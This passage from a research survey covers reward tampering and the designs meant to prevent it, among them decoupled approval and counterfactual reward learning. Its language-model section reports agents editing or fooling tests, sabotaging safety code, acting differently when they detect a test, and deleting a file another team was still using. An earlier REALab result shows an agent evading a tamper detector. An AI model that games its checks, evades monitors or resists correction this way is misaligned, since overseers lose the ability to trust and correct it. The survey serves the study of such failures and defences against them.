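MCVL resembles the "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues described in 2016, which foresees the effects of a self-modification and judges them by its current utility function. But their theorem doesn't apply to MCVL, which treats learning from a transition as a modification. In their framework, a Q-learning agent doesn't modify itself when it updates its values, because it still follows the same rule for turning its whole history into an action. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, while MCVL has to estimate the effect by running the training.

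A realistic agent avoids harmful modifications, while the MCVL agent chooses its actions in the ordinary way and may well press the button in Reacher while exploring. The check only keeps it from learning to press the button again. This helps little if a single act of tampering does lasting damage, or if nobody can reset the environment afterwards.

Like the realistic agent, an agent trained with MCVL can resist correction, though in a milder form. If the designers fix a mistake in the reward function during training, the new rewards will differ from the old reward model's predictions, so MCVL may reject the experiences that would teach the agent its new goal. The designers would have to retrain the reward model first. But the check gives the agent no new reason to stop them, because it plays no part in choosing the agent's actions.

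Small mistakes could also add up. The $2\epsilon$ guarantee covers one transition at a time, and nothing in it limits the total loss from accepting thousands. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a severe version of this problem in the framework from 2016. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, then after $t$ steps of possible self-modification its loss can reach

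$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A modification that ruins everything from step 67 onwards lowers the agent's discounted utility at the start by less than 0.01, so an agent with that much tolerance may accept it. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 here, however long it runs. These worst cases are for agents that can rewrite themselves at will, which MCVL's agent can't do, but they are still a reason to measure performance over long training runs as well as at each check.

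### Staying close to a trusted policy

The main rival to MCVL needs no forecasts. It starts from a policy that people already trust and penalises the agent for straying from it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give this approach a theoretical basis. They assume that the reward the agent receives has a correlation of $c > 0$ with the intended reward in the situations that the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Their agent maximises

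$$J(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{trusted}})}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return from received rewards and $\mu_\pi$ describes how much time the policy spends in each state taking each action. The divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{trusted}} - 1$ over the new policy's behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the intended reward improves if the gain in received reward, measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$. If $c = 0.8$ and the agent spends all its time in situations where the trusted policy spends 1 percent of its time, then $\chi^2$ is 99, and the received reward has to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. If the trusted policy never visits those situations, the theorem guarantees nothing, whether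 the agent is tampering there or has found a much better way to do the task.

Developers of language models more often penalise the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio and so grows much more slowly than $\chi^2$. If an agent always does something that the trusted policy does once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 14, while $\chi^2$ is about a million. Developers also usually compare the probabilities of actions, not the time spent in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that slightly lower doses barely changed the action probabilities but led to dangerous glucose levels.

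Their method improved on the trusted policy in all five test environments, but by very different amounts. In their version of the tomato gridworld, the trusted policy scored 5.86, unrestricted training on the flawed reward scored 2.35, and the best penalised agent scored 9.17. In a pandemic simulation, the trusted policy scored $-12.26$ and training on the intended reward scored $-2.65$. The best penalised agent scored $-10.24$, closing only about a fifth of that gap.

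Opryshko and colleagues argue that sometimes no penalty strength $\lambda$ works. Suppose the trusted policy receives a reward of 10, the best honest policy 20 and a hacking policy 100, and their divergences from the trusted policy are 0, 2 and 4. The honest policy beats the trusted one only if $20 - 2\lambda > 10$, which requires $\lambda < 5$. It beats the hacking policy only if $20 - 2\lambda > 100 - 4\lambda$, which requires $\lambda > 40$. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found no suitable $\lambda$ for any of the ten seeds. In Absent Supervisor, they found one for 40 to 100 percent of seeds, depending on the divergence and how they added randomness to the policies. They compared three fixed policies without training any penalised agents. They also used the frozen policy as the trusted one, and a better trusted policy would have made the method look better.

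Even when a suitable $\lambda$ exists, designers have to find it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their method using the intended reward, which designers normally can't measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the agent against the worst reward function consistent with the assumed correlation. They also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited situations that the trusted policy never visited, because the network that estimates the divergence hadn't trained long enough.

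*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a method that restricts training updates to a few trusted directions. Ordinary training led to hacking within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, hacking didn't take over within 400 steps, but the model was less able to adapt. With five or ten directions, the method held off hacking for about 200 steps, and the model kept more of its real performance.

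The trusted policy may be only an approximation. If designers train a model to imitate careful people, the penalty keeps the agent close to the model but not necessarily to the people, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to an action that no careful person would take. An agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only about 7 from the model, but an infinite one from the people.

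## Learning the goal from feedback the agent can influence

Clean seed data and a trusted policy both come from situations where the agent couldn't interfere. But many agents will have to keep learning from people they deal with every day and can influence. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, which would raise the ratings. There is no version of the user outside the assistant's influence who could provide the ratings instead.

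Not everyone would call this tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves the term "feedback tampering" for deep and lasting changes, such as changes to what a user values, and calls it "feedback gaming" when the agent only exploits flaws in how people give feedback.

### When any reward could be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They add a corruption function $C_s$ to the usual MDP, which turns the intended reward $R_*(s)$ in state $s$ into the observed reward:

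$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R_*(s))$$

In an ordinary state, $C_s$ changes nothing. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the intended reward is.

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem: if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case regret below half of the maximum. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

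The theorem covers some very strange worlds, so the next result assumes that at most $q$ states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats reward as evidence about the intended reward, instead of maximising it directly, can do badly. It settles on whichever observed reward looks like the best sign of a high intended reward, and a corrupt state may be the one that shows it. In the environments constructed to show this, the agent's average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and rewards run from 0 to 1. With 100 states, this limit is 0.99.

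They also ran a small gridworld with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of 0.009. An agent that chose at random among the tiles with high observed reward, then stayed there, averaged an intended reward between 0.67 and 0.77. Choosing at random helps only when good tiles outnumber corrupt ones.

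Giving the agent more information helps more reliably. An ordinary learner receives feedback about a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against feedback from elsewhere. With decoupled feedback, the agent can be in one state and learn about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives feedback that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong, so both values are correct. An ordinary learner would observe only 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and could conclude only that at least one of those values is correct.

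The agent can work out a state's reward if it receives a report of that reward in one state known to be safe, such as the lab, or in more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of states with false reports. With $q = 2$, reports from five states are enough, because at least three of them are true. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values and careful evaluations by a supervisor could meet this condition. Watching people act is less reliable, because an action mostly shows how someone compares the states they could reach from where they are.

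This kind of cross-checking works well for a broken sensor in one place. But if the agent has manipulated its user, the user may give the same false answer everywhere, and a majority vote among those answers would be useless.

### A goal the agent can discover but not choose

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, define what it would mean for an agent to have no influence over the goal it learns. Let $h$ be the agent's history of actions and observations, and let $\mu$ be a possible environment. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its probability for each reward function $R$ has the form

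$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The first factor depends only on the environment, so the agent can find out which reward function is right but can't change which one is right. The second factor is ordinary learning about the world.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. If the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because $10 - 1$ is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

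A weaker condition is that the agent can't shift the average reward function that the learning process will produce. Armstrong and colleagues call a process that meets this condition unriggable, and show that it can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other colour wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

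Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can influence that reward by writing in the envelope. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told instead to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never turned it on.

The experiment used Q-learning in a gridworld version of the career example, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and the experiment used this as the correct goal.

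| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Correct value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

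In the second row, the standard agent could predict the answer, but it avoided asking because it could give the banker's reward half the weight as long as nobody had answered.

Both agents were model-free, and Q-learning had to handle only 36 states, one for each combination of three possible beliefs about the goal and twelve locations. But the researchers had already worked out the counterfactual for them. In a larger world, predicting what people would have said takes a model. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

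### Inferring what the user wants

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward parameters $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact about the world, and the user's words or actions $D$ as evidence. After taking action $A$ in state $S$, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D, S, A) \propto P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)\, P(\Theta_*)$$

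The agent then scores plans by the intended reward it expects, taking into account what it would learn along the way. Under conditions like those for current-RF optimisation, its only possible instrumental goal concerning the data is to make them more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. But wanting more information can be a problem, since an agent might interrogate the user by force.

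What the agent learns from a message depends on the likelihood $P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$, the probability of the message given what the user really wants. Suppose the agent thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, and the user names the right one 90 percent of the time. If the user sends the message "rocks", the probability of rocks should rise to 0.9. If the agent forged that message and would have done so whatever the goal was, the probability should stay at 0.5. An agent whose likelihood leaves out forgery would raise it to 0.9 anyway.

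The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes $\Theta_*$, so the designer has to specify it. A common choice assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for a forged message. The wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. With 1,000 candidate plans, 100 simulated futures for each plan and 1,000 possible reward functions, the agent must compute 100 million posterior probabilities to make one decision.

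The second method is a counterfactual reward function. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimizes that function. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have given it a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Avoiding the user wouldn't help it, because that wouldn't change what the user would have done under the safe policy.

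With this approach, the designer doesn't need to supply a likelihood if the agent can learn how users react, and if they would react the same way under the safe policy. But the agent has to predict what would happen under the safe policy as well as what will actually happen, and it may ignore real corrections. Suppose the user asks it to stop after it has made a million diamonds. Under the safe policy there would have been no diamonds, so the user would never have asked, and the agent may keep making them.

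In return, both kinds of agent can prepare for changes to their goal, unlike a TI-ignoring agent. For example, they might hold off on starting a process that is hard to stop if they expect the user to regret it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. If that process starts to cause trouble, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

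### Ruling out actions that distort the evidence

Everitt and Hutter take a different route in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns its utility function from rewards, but may only take actions that leave those rewards trustworthy. It has two separate sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, given its current beliefs $C(u)$ about the utility function. In honest states the two should match. If the agent has fixed its sensor to show 1, $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1, but $C(1 \mid s)$ is usually lower. The agent may take an action only if

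$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action could lead to.

For example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function in which losing is worth $-1$, and 1/3 to one in which losing is worth 1. Without the constraint, it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. Only the second utility function fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the plan at 1. The constraint forbids this plan, because $B(1 \mid s)$ would be 1 while $C(1 \mid s)$ is 1/3. Losing without touching the sensor is worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

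The constraint works because it stops the agent from expecting its beliefs to move in a particular direction. The agent expects each reward with probability $B(r \mid s)$, which for a permitted action equals $C(r \mid s)$. On average, its belief in a utility function $u$ after it sees the reward is therefore the belief it started with:

$$\sum_r C(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

A decision to look in the fridge shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk in it, though seeing the milk should.

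One advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering. In a test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where a distorted sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an undistorted sensor. But the theory covers just one action and one reward, and the two sets of beliefs have to match in honest states. The test had only ten possible utility functions, and two well-chosen honest states were enough to make the beliefs match. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive the method is to approximate beliefs. Some tampering also passes the check, such as freezing the sensor at 0 in a position that every utility function scores at 0.

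### Taking one action and asking about another

These designs require the agent to infer hidden preferences, consider other histories or compare two sets of predictions, none of which a model-free learner does. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that such a learner can use. It builds on the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents.

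The feedback is a person's approval, $\delta(s,k)$, which rates how good it would be to take action $k$ in state $s$. The rating already covers the long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise approval one step at a time, with $\gamma = 0$. The agent therefore has no reason to create an opportunity to tamper later, but it still has a reason to tamper now if doing so raises the rating it is about to receive.

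One way to remove that reason would be for a person to rate every action before the agent carries it out, since an action can't affect a rating that already exists. But the agent would have to wait for the person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy, and independently draws a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
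2. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. It asks for approval of $k$ and receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the new state.
4. It adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the rating.

With $\theta$ now standing for the parameters of the policy, the adjustment is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\left(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

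The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make $k$ more likely. The corruption depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$, so the average adjustment splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right]$$

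The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The agent can't make every action more likely at once, so an equal bonus for every query has no effect on average. If the agent asked about the action it had just taken, the bonus would go mostly to queries about tampering, and the two parts wouldn't separate.

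Suppose work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent does each half the time. If it asks for a rating of the action it just took, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it took, half the ratings of each action are inflated. Work then averages $1 + 5 = 6$ and tampering averages $0 + 5 = 5$, so work still rates higher by 1.

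The person doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work. But the proof assumes that approval is accurate, and that corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. The proof also covers only the average adjustment. Individual adjustments can be far off, and a bonus much larger than the real differences in approval would make learning noisy.

### A trap in the Q-learning version

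Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, which moves its estimate for the query $k$ towards the rating. Drawing the two actions independently isn't enough here, because the policy changes during training. While the estimates favour tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so those queries tend to get inflated ratings. When the estimates come to favour work, the agent mostly works and asks about work, gets honest ratings, and lowers its estimate for work again.

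Dividing the learning rate by the probability of asking about $k$ corrects this. If the agent asks about one action a tenth as often as another, each answer about it counts ten times as much. Corruption therefore raises all the estimates equally on average. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between estimates converge to the true differences in approval.

They tried this 100 times in a two-action problem with the same numbers as the example above. With the correction, the estimates favoured the honest action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, the estimates did so in 15 runs, and when the agent asked about the action it took, they did so in none.

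### Rewards made of blocks

Kumar and colleagues' REALab platform puts the feedback inside a simulated 3D world. In the main version, the gap between two blocks stores the current feedback value, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door, behind which is a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampered if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The results, from 2020, average two training runs for most agents:

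| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learner with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

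The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often than that. Using approval accounted for most of the improvement over the standard learner, and decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. Agents that asked about their own actions typically collected apples until they came across a block, and then threw it.

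The penalty did so badly because the agent learned to evade the detector by turning back and forth between the blocks and nudging each one slightly. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

In a second task, where the ratings themselves discouraged tampering, all the approval agents tampered in 3 percent of episodes or fewer, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the person giving approval can't spot tampering. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states each, the decoupled policy-gradient agent always reached at least 80 percent of the approver's own return. The agent that asked about its own actions did so on 35 percent of the problems.

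### Tampering that improves its own rating

The assumption of equal corruption is the weakest part of the proof, and Uesato and colleagues say it is too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, which would raise the rating for persuasion but not for honest work.

In the example with work and tampering, suppose the bonus of 10 now goes only to questions about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, tampering averages $10p$ and work averages 1, so the agent still learns to work as long as $p$ is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind is possible if tampering is rare enough, though they haven't proved one. A low $p$ would not protect an agent that asked about its own actions, because every act of tampering would earn the full 10.

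Even this margin disappears if the change is permanent. Once the user likes being persuaded, their answer to every later question about persuasion includes the bonus, whatever the agent does in the meantime. Decoupling therefore protects a learner better from temporary distortions than from lasting changes in the people who rate it.

### Foresight has to come from the overseer

Decoupled approval keeps model-free learning's simple updates, which need little computation, with one rating per step and no world model. But it loses the ability to work out long-term value from reward. In the five-cell corridor, Q-learning started with a single reward at the goal and worked backwards to values of 0.9 and 0.81. An approval agent can't do this because it looks only one step ahead. It finds the goal only if the overseer approves of moving towards it from every cell, so the overseer must already know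 the way.

In their experiments, Uesato and colleagues took the overseer's approval from a Q-network they had already trained on the same task with secure rewards. A designer who had such a network could use it as the agent. They showed that an agent can learn from a competent overseer without tampering, but they didn't test whether it can learn a task that the overseer couldn't do.

With a human overseer, the ratings would also take too long. Training took about 100 million steps, and a person who rated one action per second would need more than three years without a break. Other approval methods need far less feedback. Uesato and colleagues mention agents that learned an Atari bowling game from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. However, decoupling makes each rating harder, because the overseer has to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take.

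Larger actions would make the overseer's job more natural, since it is easier to judge whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should turn a joint by two degrees. If a single action is a complete mathematical proof, the overseer only has to check the proof and needn't know how to find it. But a larger action can contain a sequence of smaller ones that ends in tampering, so an agent that looks only one step ahead may still be able to tamper. *MONA* (2025) uses the same combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval to reduce multi-step reward hacking.

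Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) to address the overseer's limits. The overseer judges with help from the agent trained so far, and the next agent learns from those better judgments. Steven Byrnes doubts that any such algorithm would work very well. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to salvage the idea of approval without relying on IDA.

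Byrnes considers a planning agent that judges each plan by what its overseer would think of it now. The overseer would now hate a plan to brainwash them, even if they would approve of it afterwards. In theory, this solves what Demski called the hard problem of wireheading, but Byrnes sees two practical difficulties. First, the agent would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned imitation of the overseer, which might be wrong. Second, the imitation would be limited to what the overseer knows. For example, an agent inventing advanced nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and the imitation couldn't evaluate that idea because the overseer wouldn't understand it.

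Decoupled approval largely avoids the first difficulty, because it can use the real overseer's feedback on one action per step. It doesn't avoid the second, since an overseer who can't understand a proposal can't rate it accurately either.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows how a mind can use imagined approval and still be capable. He describes Alex, who is proud of his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick might work on the real Hugh, but as soon as Alex thinks of it, he imagines Hugh disapproving. People motivated this way still do difficult work, including work that the person they admire couldn't understand.

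One commenter objected that no feedback loop corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. The same commenter wondered whether people have this problem too, since many of the cleverest go into fields such as mathematics, where others can easily check their work. Another thought Byrnes had dismissed IDA too quickly, and suggested rewarding an agent for explanations that a simulated overseer can understand. This commenter argued that an unfamiliar concept must have come from more familiar ones, so the agent might be able to explain it step by step. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case study of how motivation can work, and that he doesn't yet have a plan for building such an agent. He writes that he doesn't know whether the human example can solve either of his two difficulties.

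## Reward tampering in the training of language-model agents

Most of the designs described so far have run only in gridworlds, simulated rooms and simulated robots. But companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code, use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. The training is model-free, yet these agents can plan, and they often work on the same computer as the tests that score them.

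### From a score to a change in behaviour

A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and has it make several attempts, each a long piece of text that can include reasoning, commands and finished code. A scorer then gives each attempt a single number. For code, the scorer is usually a set of automated tests. For tasks without a checkable answer, it may be a reward model or a second language model acting as a judge.

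A common way to turn these numbers into an update is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the attempts at one task with each other. If attempt $y_i$ at task $x$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Leaving out refinements that keep each step small, the policy's parameters then change by

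$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This update is a policy gradient, the same kind that decoupled approval uses.

Suppose one of four attempts passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about $-0.58$. The advantages are the same if the successful attempt passed by editing the tests. The update then reinforces the whole text of that attempt, including any reasoning that led to the edit.

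No part of this procedure predicts how the world will respond to an action, so the training is as model-free as Q-learning. But like the agent that learned to plan in Sokoban, a language model is not clearly model-free or model-based. It can read a test file, work out what would happen if it changed a line, and compare that with doing the repair. It learned what it needs to know for this from human writing, before reinforcement learning began.

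Tampering is also easier for a language model to discover. The Q-learner in the ten-step example had to stumble on it, but a language model that already knows what tests are for can try it on purpose the first time the work gets difficult. This weakens Turner's argument that sensible agents may never try tampering.

### Editing the tests and fooling the tests

For a coding task, the implemented reward function is the tests and the program that runs them. An agent tampers with it by editing the tests or by making the program report success without running them. An agent that writes code to return the expected answers for the known test cases is gaming the reward function, since the tests are intact and still run on the code it submits. Looking up a published solution is also cheating, but it too leaves the reward function intact.

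Some benchmarks measure reward tampering separately from other reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could either hard-code the answers or edit the test files, and used a separate detector for edits. A language model acting as judge caught unambiguous cases of hacking very well, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) also measures tampering with the evaluator as its own category, for agents that build machine-learning models.

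More often, a published rate covers all exploits, including tampering. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring an answer from stray metadata, or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent, but that range doesn't show how many were tampering.

Users' complaints give a rough idea of how much agent misbehaviour is reward hacking or test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and a report can have both labels. Users may be less likely to notice an edited test than a deleted folder, so the reports may undercount test tampering.

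A deployed agent that edits its user's tests isn't normally changing the reward that trains it, because training is over. The edits may come from a habit that training reinforced, but testing this requires experiments on the training itself.

### From small cheats to larger ones

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the mildest, it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave the model a task it had not trained on, with access to the code that computed its reward.

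The model rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those, it also changed the tests to hide the change. A comparable model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model not to flatter people made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. The rates are tiny and the model is long out of date, but the result showed that an agent can move from gaming to tampering without ever being rewarded for tampering.

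In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. They first used invented documents to teach a model ways to make the test program report success for code that doesn't work. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers had it work on a codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still often misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

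Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced misbehaviour elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still cheated at almost every opportunity. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn a general habit of breaking rules. The instruction therefore reduces the side effects of tampering without preventing it. Because the researchers had included the tricks in text the model read, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

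Some independent evidence suggests that training on small cheats can lead to larger ones. According to *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of minor reward hacking went on to hack even when doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight, though they may have detected that they were being tested.

Whether such models pursue reward for its own sake is a separate question, and the evidence on it conflicts. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested models at different stages of reinforcement learning to see whether they followed a grader or another authority when the two conflicted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect.

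### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, published a comparison on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant ran five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The figures for Claude and Grok in this table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

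| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than reward tampering. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space left the scorer alone but deleted a large file that another team was still using.

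The rates also depend heavily on the test. The two Claude models tie in Gray Swan's results, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark. In one of its environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low score could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

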